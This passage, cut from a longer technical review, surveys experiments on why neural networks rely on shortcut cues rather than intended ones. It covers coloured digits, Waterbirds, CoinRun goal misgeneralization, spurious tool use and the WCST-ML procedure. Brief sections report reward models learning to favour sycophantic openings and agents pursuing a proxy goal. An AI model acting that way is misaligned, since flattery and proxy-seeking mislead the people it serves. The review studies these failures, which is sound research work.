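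The same calculation explains why a network may take a long time to tell two correlated cues apart, but not why it would prefer the shortcut, because it gives both cues equal availability. It also means an experimenter who wants to vary correlation while holding ease constant should fix how the cue appears in the input, rather than assume its measured availability will stay the same.

How easily a network learns a cue also depends on what it learned before. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish dogs from cats in pictures where 95% of the cats and 5% of the dogs were dark. With the same correlation between colour and label, a network that started from random parameters relied on the colour shortcut, but one pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats, relied more on the animal. In the pretrained network, the true label was more available than the shortcut throughout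 training.

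## Experiments that vary correlation and ease separately

A direct test of the standard account changes how often a cue points to the correct label without changing the cue's appearance. The study of five pneumonia cohorts did this with the hospital as the cue, and Nagarajan and colleagues did it by duplicating training pictures. In both cases, networks relied more on the cue as its correlation with the label rose. Understanding how networks choose between cues also requires knowing how predictive the competing cue is and how much an ideal learner would rely on each. Such a learner gives a two-valued cue the weight log(ρ/(1 − ρ)).

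### Coloured digits

The coloured digits in the gradient starvation experiment follow the design of Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues introduced in 2019. In training, colour matches the label 85% of the time and shape only 75%. In the test set, colour matches the label only 10% of the time.

The table compares their networks, averaged over ten runs, with two simple rules.

| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
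|---|---|---|
| Network trained on coloured digits | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Network trained on grey digits | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Rule "go by colour" | 85% | 10% |
| Rule "go by shape" | 75% | 75% |

The network trained on grey digits had no trouble learning shape. The one trained on coloured digits mostly went by colour, as the standard account predicts. Its test accuracy of 17.1% implies that it followed shape in roughly one out of nine cases where shape and colour conflicted. The ideal learner goes by colour more consistently than that, so the network's reliance on colour was not excessive. Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge that "any algorithm purely minimizing training error" will tend to exploit the colour.

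Colored MNIST can't separate the effects of correlation and ease, because colour predicts the label better than digit shape does and is almost certainly easier to extract. A test that separates them needs an easy cue that predicts the label less well than a hard one.

### Birds and backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues, who derived the break-even condition for wide networks, ran such a test on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut from one collection of photographs and pasted onto land or water scenes from another. The network has to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. In every training set, the bird matched the label 99% of the time, and the researchers varied only how often the background did. At each setting, they trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on 1,200 pictures, then tested it on pictures in which bird and background agreed and on others in which they conflicted.

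As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose steeply on pictures where the cues agreed and fell on pictures where they conflicted. The backgrounds came from the same pool throughout, so correlation must have caused the change.

Ranking the cues by correlation doesn't explain the size of the change. The ideal learner would give the bird a weight of 4.60 and a background with a predictivity of 0.9 a weight of 2.20, so it would follow the bird whenever the two conflicted, unless the background's predictivity exceeded 0.99. Accordingly, Hermann and colleagues' optimal classifier was far less sensitive to the background than the network was. They found the same pattern in CelebA's celebrity photographs, where the label was "attractive" and the competing cue was a smile.

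They conclude that the background must be more available than the bird, since predictivity can't explain the excess. The comparison behind this argument is a little unfair, because the network has to work out the type of bird from pixels. If it can recognise the type only 75% of the time after 1,200 pictures, its estimate of the type deserves a weight of just 1.10, and relying more on a background with a predictivity of 0.9 would be correct. On this reading, a cue that is hard to extract is in effect less predictive.

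Hermann and colleagues also varied the ease of extraction directly, at several fixed levels of predictivity. They enlarged the bird, deleted up to eight of nine squares of background, turned the background grey, filtered out its fine detail or covered it with noise. The networks generally relied more on the bird when the background was smaller, plainer or noisier. The background still influenced a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet when only its final layer was trained, though pretraining helped.

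Some of these changes affect more than ease. Enlarging the bird makes it easier to see and also covers more of the background. Deleting eight squares may remove the water altogether, which lowers the predictivity of what remains. Turning the background grey is a cleaner test because a grey lake is still recognisable as a lake.

*Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* measures availability directly instead of inferring it by elimination. In a pretrained ResNet-18, the labels that a shortcut would assign in Waterbirds and CelebA were more available than the true labels, although they were less predictive. However, the researchers found these shortcut labels by inspecting which examples a trained network got right and wrong. They had therefore already selected labels that fit the network's predictions, which makes the high availability less surprising.

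### A coin at the end of the level

Correlation has a similar effect in reinforcement learning, where an agent acts in an environment and training strengthens whatever behavior led to reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and earns its reward by reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going to the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers then placed the coin at random, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

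They then trained agents with the coin placed at random in some share of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and larger shares helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper, replicated the experiment but moved the coin less, placing it anywhere in the last 20% of the training level. Agents trained this way could find the coin anywhere in a level.

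Langosco and colleagues found a more persistent shortcut in a maze where a mouse has to find a piece of cheese. They confined the cheese to a region in the upper right corner and enlarged the region step by step. As the region grew, the agent got better at finding cheese elsewhere, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Weakening the link reduced reliance on location in both games, but one game required much more weakening than the other. An ideal learner would abandon location in either game after a few exceptions, because only the coin or the cheese always marks the reward. The difference may arise partly because a mouse that heads for the corner still ends up close to cheese lying near it, whereas a runner that jumps over a coin gets nothing.

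Different parts of a single CoinRun agent can rely on different cues. Each agent had an "actor", which chooses moves, and a "critic", which estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions at the end wall, and a coin's presence had no discernible effect on these values. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor kept going through it in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. The actor had learned to go right and the critic had learned to value the wall, although both trained on the same levels with the same correlations.

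Langosco and colleagues treat a correlated proxy as necessary but not sufficient for this kind of failure. They expect the learning algorithm's inductive biases to determine the outcome in most cases, and expect agents to favour proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or occur more often.

### An easy cue against a better one

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) varied how well one cue predicted the label while another predicted it perfectly. Each image showed one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. For example, shape might always determine the label, while colour matched it with a probability from 0.1 (chance) to 0.9. After training, they fitted linear classifiers to the network's activations to measure how well each cue could still be decoded, and compared the results with those from an untrained network.

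The perfect cue became easier to read. The partly correlated cue generally became harder to read or stayed as it was, and the amount of suppression hardly depended on its correlation. This cue became slightly easier to read than in the untrained network only at a probability of 0.9. AlexNet and ResNet-50 both showed this pattern.

This result is unexpected if networks take up cues in proportion to their correlation with the labels. However, the experiment measures what a network represents, which can differ from what it relies on. An ideal learner also has no use for a second cue when the first is always right, so it would not rely on the second cue at any probability below 1. The networks departed from this only at the very top of the probability range.

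Their other experiment does measure reliance, and is one of the clearest counterexamples to ranking cues by correlation. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. A single linear layer could read the easy cue in one half of the list, while the hard cue in the other half required an XOR computation. The researchers kept the hard cue's predictivity at 0.9 and raised the easy cue's from 0.5 to 1. They trained a small fully connected network on 256 examples and measured its reliance on each cue by making the other one uninformative.

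When the easy cue was barely predictive, the network relied on the hard one. As the easy cue became more predictive, the network relied on it more and on the hard cue less. It switched too early, preferring the easy cue when that cue's predictiveness was 0.8 and the hard cue's was still 0.9. The ideal learner would rely on the hard cue in that case.

Competition from the easy cue kept the network from learning the hard one. Difficulty detecting the hard cue can't fully explain this result, as it might in Waterbirds, because the same network learned that cue when no better one was available. Hermann and Lampinen could reliably decode the hard cue from the network's last hidden layer only when the network was using it, but they could decode the easy cue fairly well even when it didn't predict the label. The training set was small, however, and with more examples the network might have switched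 cues closer to the point where the two are equally predictive.

### Setting predictivity and amplification by hand

The experiment above has only two levels of ease because its cues are either linear or XOR. Hermann and colleagues built artificial data in which ease varies continuously. For each example, they drew two hidden numbers, one for each cue, from the same bell curves as in their kernel analysis. They then multiplied each number by its cue's amplification and wrote the result into a list of 100 inputs, along its own random direction. Amplification doesn't affect predictivity, because scaling a cue doesn't change how often it is right.

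The core cue always had a predictivity of 0.9. The shortcut cue was never more predictive than the core cue, and it was amplified at least as much.

To measure reliance, they presented a trained network with 900 combinations of the two hidden numbers, spread evenly over a grid. Let a be the share of combinations for which the network's answer matches the sign of the shortcut, and b the share for which it matches the sign of the core cue. When neither share is below one half, their formula amounts to

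reliance = 2(a − b).

A network's score is +1 if it uses only the shortcut and −1 if it uses only the core cue. Its shortcut bias is this score minus the score of an optimal linear classifier.

The subtraction has a large effect here because the two hidden numbers had a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so much of the information in the shortcut is already in the core cue. A short calculation shows that the optimal classifier gives no weight to a shortcut with a predictivity of about 0.78. For a shortcut at 0.85, the optimal classifier's reliance score is about −0.67. A network with a shortcut bias of 0.5 at that setting would therefore still rely more on the core cue. It would rely more on the shortcut only if its bias exceeded about 0.67.

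The standard network in these experiments had eight layers of ReLU units, and results were averaged over ten runs. When the cues were equally predictive, the network relied more on the more amplified one. With enough extra amplification of the shortcut, the network relied more on it even when it was less predictive than the other cue.

How much amplification is enough depends on the predictivity gap and on the network. By the kernel condition, a shortcut at 0.85 needs about 1.24 times the amplification of a core cue at 0.9. The experiments on architecture used ratios of 32 and 64, so they support the direction of that condition but don't test the break-even point. Several other changes moved the networks towards the shortcut:

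- Depth: with the shortcut at 0.85 and an amplification ratio of 64, bias grew as the researchers added layers.
- Nonlinearity: networks with ReLU or tanh units had a larger bias than networks with linear units, which were relatively unbiased. One nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias.
- Nesting: when the researchers passed the core cue through a random network before writing it into the input, so that a learner had to undo several layers to recover it, networks preferred a cue that was less deeply buried.

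The linear networks serve as a control. They received the same data with the same amplifications and stayed close to the optimal classifier, so a simple learner could use the information about the core cue. The nonlinear networks' excess reliance on the shortcut must therefore come from how they learn.

The researchers repeated the test with pictures containing a circle and a square, and let each hidden number set the colour of one shape. They amplified a cue by enlarging its shape so that it covered more pixels. When the cues were equally predictive, a ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. With a circle four times the area of the square, the network remained biased towards the circle even when it was the less predictive cue. This may partly explain why networks rely so much on backgrounds when classifying birds, since a background usually covers most of the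 picture.

### The complexity of the cue

Amplification makes a cue stronger, but many intended cues are hard to learn because they take more computation. In *Complexity Matters*, Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024) varied both this kind of difficulty and correlation. The inputs are lists of +1s and −1s, and some of the cues are parities, the products of chosen sets of entries. A parity of four entries is much easier for a network to learn than a parity of ten. The core cue always gives the correct label, while the spurious cue agrees with the label in a chosen share of examples, called its predictivity.

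A network with one hidden layer of 100 units, trained on an unlimited supply of fresh examples, took longer to learn the core cue when the spurious cue was simpler or more strongly correlated with the label. Even a spurious cue nearly as complex as the core cue delayed learning.

Learning time hardly changed until the correlation reached a threshold, and then rose suddenly. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the gradient on the spurious cue overtakes the gradient on the core cue only above a certain correlation, and that units that have specialised in the spurious cue then become difficult to retrain. This fits the first-step formula for linear models, in which correlation and amplitude multiply.

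Even when the spurious cue was right in 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the core cue perfectly. A separate group of hidden units continued to represent the spurious cue. With limited data, networks that learned the core cue more slowly also performed worse at the end of training. So a developer who stops training early or has few examples may end up with a network that relies on a shortcut, when training longer on more data would have overcome that reliance.

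Whether a correlation does harm can also depend on the difficulty of the intended task. *Spurious Correlations and Where to Find Them* (2023) varied the complexity of the boundary that a network had to learn from the intended cue. Networks relied on the spurious cue only when the cues depended strongly on each other in the training data, and even then not if the intended boundary was simple. Reliance grew as the boundary became more complex and was weaker in networks with more capacity.

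The finding on capacity is compatible with Hermann and colleagues' finding that deeper networks were more biased. In their data, a linear classifier can already use the core cue, so extra layers don't give the network access to anything new. When the core cue requires a complicated boundary, however, a small network may be unable to represent it at all. Extra capacity can let a network use the intended cue, but it can also strengthen the bias toward easy cues, and the net effect presumably depends on the task.

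### Extractability and evidence in language models

For text, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, measured how easy each cue was to learn before the cues competed, which avoids the circularity in the principle of least effort. They trained a classifier to detect one cue at a time and computed the cue's minimum description length, which is the number of bits needed to transmit the cue's values using a classifier that learns during transmission. A cue that the classifier learns quickly needs few bits, and they call such a cue highly extractable.

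They controlled the correlation with counterexamples. At the start, half of the training examples contained both the target cue and the spurious cue and had a positive label. The other half contained neither and had a negative label. The researchers then replaced a share p of the examples with ones that contained only the spurious cue and had a negative label. This makes the spurious cue's predictivity 1 − p and its correlation with the label (1 − p)/(1 + p).

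| Share of counterexamples | Predictivity of the spurious cue | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0.33 |

In one artificial task, the inputs were sequences of ten numbers and the spurious cue was the presence of the number 2. A second cue, the target, always predicted the label. When the target was the presence of the number 1, which is just as easy to detect as the spurious cue, a small recurrent network stopped making errors once 0.1% of the training examples were counterexamples, in which the spurious cue did not match the label. When the target was whether the first and last numbers matched, it was much harder to detect, with a description length over a thousand times that of the spurious cue. The network then kept making errors even when counterexamples made up a large part of the training data.

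They then fine-tuned pretrained language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one of the 20 datasets, the target cue was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the spurious cue was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each dataset, they recorded the smallest share of counterexamples at which a model performed almost perfectly. The more extractable the target was relative to the spurious cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the target was the easier cue, models often used it even without counterexamples in the training data.

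Extractability in this sense depends on the pretrained model, so a cue in the same dataset can be an easy shortcut for one model and not for another. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that extractability is the cause. They compared different pairs of cues rather than making the same cue easier and repeating the test. Hermann and colleagues did change the ease of a single cue, and their results make a causal reading more plausible, though they come from other kinds of network.

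*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extended the hypothesis to reinforcement learning and found a bias in the same direction.

### Tool use and preference training

Developers now train language models heavily after pretraining, either by rewarding successful behaviour or by using pairs of answers in which people prefer one. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, tested whether rewarding correct answers teaches a model to choose tools based on irrelevant cues. Their training set had 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which running code is useful. They attached a meaningless cue to every factual question, and later to mathematics problems, to see whether the cue alone would trigger a search.

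One cue was a tag that looked like a web index label. After training, the model searched the web on 40.1% of school mathematics problems with the tag and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. The question type always indicated the appropriate tool, so an ideal learner would have ignored the tag.

In every run, the cue accompanied all questions of one type and none of the other, so the correlation never changed. Reliance still varied widely between cues. A tag reading "reference" raised searching on the school mathematics problems by 20.1 percentage points, while an instruction about answer format raised it by 9.5 points.

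When Yang and colleagues attached cues that looked like program code to the factual questions, searching increased by at most 3.5 percentage points. When they attached the code-like cues to the mathematics problems, the model showed little or no tendency to run code on factual questions. The model had improved a great deal at factual questions during training but hardly at all at mathematics. They infer that a model has to become competent with a tool before it can form a shortcut to it, and that the shortcut is stronger when the cue's meaning suits the tool. The claim about meaning has better support than the claim about competence, which rests on two tasks, one learned and one not, that differ in many other ways.

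Experiments on preference training are not very informative about correlation strength either. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 models of three sizes on data in which 10% or 90% of the examples contained a spurious pattern, such as a date that appeared only in the correct answers. They tested three training methods and nine patterns. Accuracy was often lower at 90% than at 10%, most clearly when the pattern taught models to reply that a document contained no answer. In some mathematics tasks, accuracy was about the same or higher at 90%.

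The researchers measured accuracy on the task, not reliance on the pattern, so reliance may have risen with correlation despite these results. A model can learn to add an unnecessary date to its answers and still get the arithmetic right.

Reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers, can learn to rely on cues such as length or flattery. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), the researchers added a sycophantic opening to 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones. If they made the two choices independently, exactly one answer would have the opening in 68% of pairs, and it would be the preferred answer in 94% of those. The researchers tested only this level of correlation, so their experiment can't show how reliance on the opening changes with correlation.

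In a theoretical analysis in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), Moya and colleagues studied models trained by direct preference optimisation, a common method of training on preference pairs. They traced the models' reliance on a spurious cue to the average bias of the preferences towards that cue and to its correlation with the core cue. Adding ties, pairs in which neither answer is better, reduced overall reliance.

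### Networks and the ideal learner

Four of these experiments gave both cues a known predictivity, which makes it possible to compare the networks' choices with the ideal learner's.

| Experiment | Easier cue | Harder cue | Ideal learner follows | Networks follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | colour, 0.85 | shape, 0.75 | colour | mostly colour |
| Linear cue against XOR cue | linear, 0.8 | XOR, 0.9 | XOR | mostly linear |
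| Amplified cue against core cue | amplified, below 0.9 | core, 0.9 | mainly core | amplified, if the ratio is large enough |
| Waterbirds | background, varied | bird, 0.99 | bird, unless the background exceeds 0.99 | background more and more as its predictivity rises |

Colored MNIST is the only experiment in which the easier cue is also the more predictive one, and the only one in which ranking the cues by correlation predicts which cue the networks rely on. In the other three experiments, the networks gave the easy cue more influence than its predictivity warranted and the hard cue less. Correlation still had a strong effect. Wherever researchers varied a cue's correlation with the label and measured reliance on that cue, reliance rose as the correlation did.

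The evidence on how a cue's predictivity affects reliance on it is better for easy cues than for hard ones, because most researchers raised the predictivity of the easy cue and kept the hard one fixed. Qiu and colleagues varied the correlation of spurious cues at several levels of complexity, but they mainly measured the delay in learning the core cue. Researchers have therefore largely not measured how steeply reliance on a hard cue rises as that cue becomes more predictive. Developers who try to fix a shortcut by making the intended cue more predictive assume that reliance on it will rise.

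## Giving every cue the same correlation

An experimenter can give every cue the same correlation with the label. If colour, shape and size each predict the label perfectly in training but networks still rely mostly on colour, a difference in correlation can't be the reason.

This argument is valid but narrow. It doesn't show that correlation is unimportant, because every cue in such a dataset correlates with the label as strongly as possible. It also doesn't identify the actual cause, which could be any other difference between the cues.

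The stars-and-moons experiment used this design, with a single run of each network. Scimeca and colleagues turned the design into a general procedure called WCST-ML. They named it after the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which measures how flexibly people switch between rules for sorting cards.

### Training on the diagonal

For example, pictures might come in three colours and three shapes, which gives nine combinations. Each colour implies a label from 1 to 3, and so does each shape.

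| | Square | Ellipse | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 by both | 1 by colour, 2 by shape | 1 by colour, 3 by shape |
| Green | 2 by colour, 1 by shape | 2 by both | 2 by colour, 3 by shape |
| Blue | 3 by colour, 1 by shape | 3 by colour, 2 by shape | 3 by both |

The training set contains only the red squares, green ellipses and blue triangles on the diagonal of this table. Both cues have a predictivity of 1 in this set. The six combinations off the diagonal are cue conflicts, so testing on them can show which cue a network follows.

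The test uses all nine combinations in equal numbers and scores the network's answers twice, once against the colour labels and once against the shape labels. Scimeca and colleagues call each score an unbiased accuracy. A network that uses only colour gets all nine combinations right when scored against the colour labels, for an accuracy of 100%. Against the shape labels, it gets only the three diagonal combinations right, where the two labels match, so it scores 3/9, or 33.3%. With L categories per cue, this second score is 1/L.

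A shape score of 33.3% is therefore what a network gets if it ignores shape. The shape and colour scores also constrain each other, since an answer off the diagonal can match only one of the cues. A network that follows colour in three of the six off-diagonal cells and shape in the other three scores 66.7% on both. A network that gives the label matching neither cue in all six cells scores 33.3% on both, which would suggest that it uses some cue the experimenter has not labelled.

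The four cues have 81 possible combinations, and only three appear in training. A network that uses only colour scores 33.3% on each of the other cues. A network that classified by a vote among the four cues would score about 59% on each, so the design doesn't force a network to rely on a single cue.

### Colour comes first

Scimeca and colleagues applied the procedure to DSprites, a collection of 64-pixel-wide pictures of simple shapes on a black background. They added colour, which brought the collection to 2,949,120 pictures. The cues were colour, scale, shape and orientation, with three categories each, and the position of the shape varied at random. They trained a fully connected network, a ResNet-20 and a vision transformer, which divides a picture into patches and relates them by attention. They trained each network ten times, starting from different random parameters.

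All three architectures scored close to 100% on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer scored about 33.3% on every other cue, as a network that used only colour would. ResNet-20 also picked up scale, shape and orientation, in that order. The results varied little between runs.

ResNet-20's ranking of the cues below colour is based on few answers. Its score on shape can exceed 33.3% by at most the amount its score on colour falls short of 100%, so only the pictures on which it did not follow colour contribute to the ranking. The researchers got better evidence by making colour uninformative and training again. Scale then became the dominant cue, and the ranking of the remaining cues stayed the same.

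The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) goes too far in reporting that the order colour, scale, shape, orientation holds "regardless of the network architecture and the training algorithm". With all four cues available, two of the three architectures showed no order among the three cues below colour, and the experiments used only one optimiser for each architecture.

Hermann and Lampinen had earlier found a similar preference when two cues each determined the label. One training set used colour and shape, and another used shape and texture. After AlexNet was trained on the first set, a linear classifier could decode colour from its activations almost perfectly, but shape much less well. With the second set, shape was easier to decode than texture. Training sometimes made the less decodable cue harder to decode than it had been in the untrained network, even though that cue predicted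 the label perfectly. The order of preference was the same in ResNet-50.

Before the networks were trained, the linear classifier could already read the cues in the same order, with colour easiest, then shape, then texture. It could read colour perfectly from AlexNet's last convolutional layer while the parameters were still random. The principle of least effort of Geirhos and colleagues needs this kind of measure, taken before training. The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from two pairs of image cues and concerns what the networks represented, not what they relied on.

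Training time is another possible measure of how easy a cue is to learn. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports that a network favoured a low-level cue over a high-level one when both were equally present. When each cue was learned separately, the high-level cue, a set of symbols, took by far the most passes through the data.

### One simple cue against 249 complex ones

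*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a cue as simpler the fewer linear pieces a rule needs to separate the classes using that cue alone. Each example in the paper is a list of numbers, and any one of them is enough to determine the label. The first number is positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single cut-off separates them. Along each of the other numbers, the two classes alternate in five bands, so a rule needs four linear pieces.

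The researchers measured which numbers the networks relied on by scrambling some of them across the examples. Scrambling the simple number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance, while scrambling all the banded numbers changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. This held for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, and for a network with 2,000 hidden units when there were 249 banded numbers and one simple one.

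The networks could learn the bands. When the researchers removed the simple number, the same architectures reached 100% accuracy with the same amount of data. With both cues present, the networks still relied on the simple number rather than the bands, even when the simple number was right only 95% of the time.

They found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit. The photographs were slightly less useful, since GoogLeNet reached 95.4% accuracy when trained on them alone, but that small gap hardly explains why the networks ignored them.

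Shah and colleagues also proved a theorem about networks with one hidden layer whose inputs contain a simple number, a number with three bands and d − 2 numbers of pure noise. After a few steps of training, the weights on the simple number are roughly √d times as large as those on the banded number. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, object that such work relies on partly artificial datasets because it has no general definition of a feature. They provide such a definition and establish simplicity bias for networks with one hidden layer.

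Defenders of the standard account can answer the theorem by saying that training follows the raw inputs' correlation with the label, not that of the cues a person would name. The banded number, for example, is 0 for one class and either −1 or +1 for the other. If −1 and +1 are equally common, its raw value has no correlation with the label, so the first-step formula for linear models gives it no gradient, as with the two matching pixels. This version of the standard account is defensible, but it makes ease of extraction part of the meaning of "correlation".

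In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) repeated the test with digits and photographs on a small fully connected network. Swapping the digits raised the network's error to nearly 100%, while swapping the photographs made no difference. Muon, a recent optimiser that gives more weight to less prominent features, did not help.

Yunis then retrained the network repeatedly, each time blocking the directions in its weight matrices that had mattered most in earlier rounds. In later rounds, swapping the photographs produced errors above 60%. The network could evidently use the photographs once it had lost access to the digits, though its error on ordinary test pictures also rose. A linear classifier could tell cars from trucks with 65% accuracy using the early networks' middle layers and 69% using the later networks', so the early networks carried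 some information about the photographs without using it.

### Counting the solutions

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour by how many parameter settings produce each rule. Of the many settings that fit the diagonal training set, some classify all 81 combinations by colour and others by shape. If the colour settings take up far more of the parameter space, training is more likely to end in one of them.

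The researchers could not measure these volumes directly, so they looked for signs of them around particular solutions. To get a network that followed orientation, for example, they trained it on all combinations with orientation as the label. They then made three comparisons, all with ResNet-20:

- Flatness: they moved the parameters in random directions and recorded how fast the loss on the diagonal set rose. It rose slowly around colour solutions and quickly around orientation solutions.
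- Basins of attraction: they added a random disturbance to a solution, retrained the network on the diagonal set for 50 epochs and checked which cue it followed. Networks that started near a colour solution kept following colour even after large disturbances. Those that started near the other solutions drifted towards colour as the disturbance grew.
- Paths: they joined pairs of solutions by curves along which the training loss stayed near zero. On the curve from colour to orientation, the networks followed colour for most of the way.

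They attribute the difference in volume to complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Nobody can compute it in general, so they used a substitute. They varied the width of a ResNet-20's layers and counted the parameters in the smallest version that could fit a cue's labels with less than 1% training error.

| Cue | Parameters needed | Rank by basin size | Rank in ResNet-20's preferences |
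|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 1.2K | 1 | 1 |
| Scale | 4.6K | 3 | 2 |
| Shape | 17.6K | 2 | 3 |
| Orientation | over 273K | 4 | 4 |

The link from complexity to volume comes from Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. Suppose someone sets a network's parameters at random, and let P(f) be the probability that the network then computes the function f. They argue that

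P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. If a is 1, every ten extra bits of complexity lower this ceiling by a factor of 1,024.

They tested the idea on a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and one yes-or-no output. Under random settings of its parameters, some functions came up very often, and all of these had low complexity. If all 2^128 possible functions (about 3 × 10^38) were equally likely, even ten billion random settings would almost certainly produce no function twice. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) cites several measures of complexity that show the same bias, and names shortcut learning as a case where the bias does harm.

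### Weak points in the explanation

The bound limits how common complex functions can be, but it doesn't guarantee that any simple function is common. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't prove that a bias exists, only what form it takes if it does. The theory also concerns random parameters, so to apply it to trained networks, they assume that training samples roughly uniformly from the parameter settings that fit the data. Models of training in which a simple cue is learned first and then leaves little training signal for other cues explain the same preference without that assumption.

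The complexity estimates are too coarse to rely on heavily. They rise by a factor of almost four from colour to scale and again from scale to shape, and doubling the width of every layer increases the number of parameters by the same factor. The researchers therefore seem to have tried only a few widths, with colour, scale and shape each one step apart. The parameter counts also cannot be used as bits in the formula. With a = 1, they would make the ceiling for scale 2^3,400 times lower than the ceiling for colour, and ResNet-20 would hardly have picked up scale at all.

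The number of parameters a ResNet needs to learn a cue also depends on the architecture as well as the cue. It measures how easily that family of networks can learn the cue by gradient descent. This is useful to know, but it makes the explanation shallower than it sounds, since it means that ResNet-20 prefers cues that smaller versions of ResNet-20 can learn. The ranking does match ResNet-20's preferences exactly. With four cues, an unrelated ranking would do so one time in 24.

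Basin size does not match the preferences exactly. Shape ranks ahead of scale by basin size, but ResNet-20 learned scale before shape. Scimeca and colleagues describe the basins as "largely following" the preferences, which is fair for five of the six pairs of cues. But the test partly repeats the result it is supposed to explain, because a large enough disturbance turns any solution into something close to a random starting point, and the main experiment had already shown that networks trained from random starting points end up relying on colour.

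The largest network in the complexity test, about the size of a standard ResNet-20, could not fit the orientation labels to within 1% error. If the networks in the flatness and basin tests were no bigger, they did not fully fit those labels either, which might account for some of the steepness around their orientation solutions.

Flatness may be only a by-product. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite work showing that rescaling a network's parameters can turn a flat minimum into a sharp one. For example, doubling the weights of one layer in a ReLU network and halving those of the next leaves every output unchanged but alters how fast the loss rises when the weights move. Flatness also did not match the networks' preference on face images. They preferred gender to age, although the loss surface was steeper around gender solutions than around age solutions.

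If flatness caused the preference for colour, training methods that find flatter minima should strengthen that preference. Researchers commonly associate small batches with flatter minima, yet Li and colleagues found that smaller batches reduced the bias towards colour in handwritten digits. They used a different dataset, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would train networks on one diagonal set with several optimisers and check whether flatness predicts which cue the network uses.

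### Changing the preference without changing the data

Scimeca and colleagues infer from the agreement between their three architectures that a common factor depends "solely on the nature of the cues". Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, give a good reason to doubt this. They set the parameters of many kinds of network at random and measured how complex the resulting functions were. Networks with ReLU units almost always computed simple functions. Networks with tanh or sine units computed complex ones when the weights were large or there were many layers. Residual connections, which let a signal bypass a layer, and layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's signals, made the functions simpler.

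The fully connected network in the DSprites experiment used ReLU units, and standard ResNets and vision transformers have residual connections and ReLU-like units. Teney and colleagues associate these components with a bias towards simple functions. The agreement between the three architectures is therefore weaker evidence about architecture in general than their apparent differences suggest.

Teney and colleagues also tested redundant cues directly, using pictures of a handwritten digit beside a coloured band. The network had to predict a number proportional to both the digit's value and the colour's intensity. They trained two-layer networks with tanh, Gaussian or sine units and multiplied the input to each unit by a constant, which changes the complexity of the functions the network tends to learn. The networks learned the colour more easily with a small constant and the digit more easily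 with an intermediate one. With a large constant, they got worse at the digit again.

The data and the correlations were the same throughout, so this is strong evidence that inductive bias can determine which of several equally correlated cues a network prefers. The result partly supports the complexity account, since preferences changed with the complexity a network favours. But it contradicts the idea that neural networks inherently prefer simple cues.

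### Colour, or just more pixels?

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) dispute that convolutional networks prefer colour at all. They drew ten features: four coloured circles, three shapes and three textures. Each class consisted of two features shown together, such as a blue circle and a plus sign, so either feature was enough to identify the class. They trained ResNet-18 on many such sets, then tested it on pictures that combined features from different classes.

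The network's preference for a feature rose linearly with the number of pixels the feature covered. When the researchers swapped the sizes of the large and small features, the order of preference reversed. They found no preference for colour, shape or texture among features of similar size.

This could explain part of the DSprites result. Every pixel of a red square is red, while only the pixels near its edge distinguish it from an ellipse. A network can identify the colour by summing each colour channel over the whole image, wherever the object is.

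The two experiments don't contradict each other. Wolff and Wolff placed their features side by side, so they could enlarge one and leave the other alone. In DSprites, colour and shape belong to the same object, and resizing the object cannot separate them. Wolff and Wolff's shapes were also very simple. They call variation in a feature between pictures "noise", and found that varying the hue of a circle made the network prefer it less. The outline of a real animal varies a great deal. Their result shows that shape can compete with colour when it is large and clean, but not that it does so in photographs.

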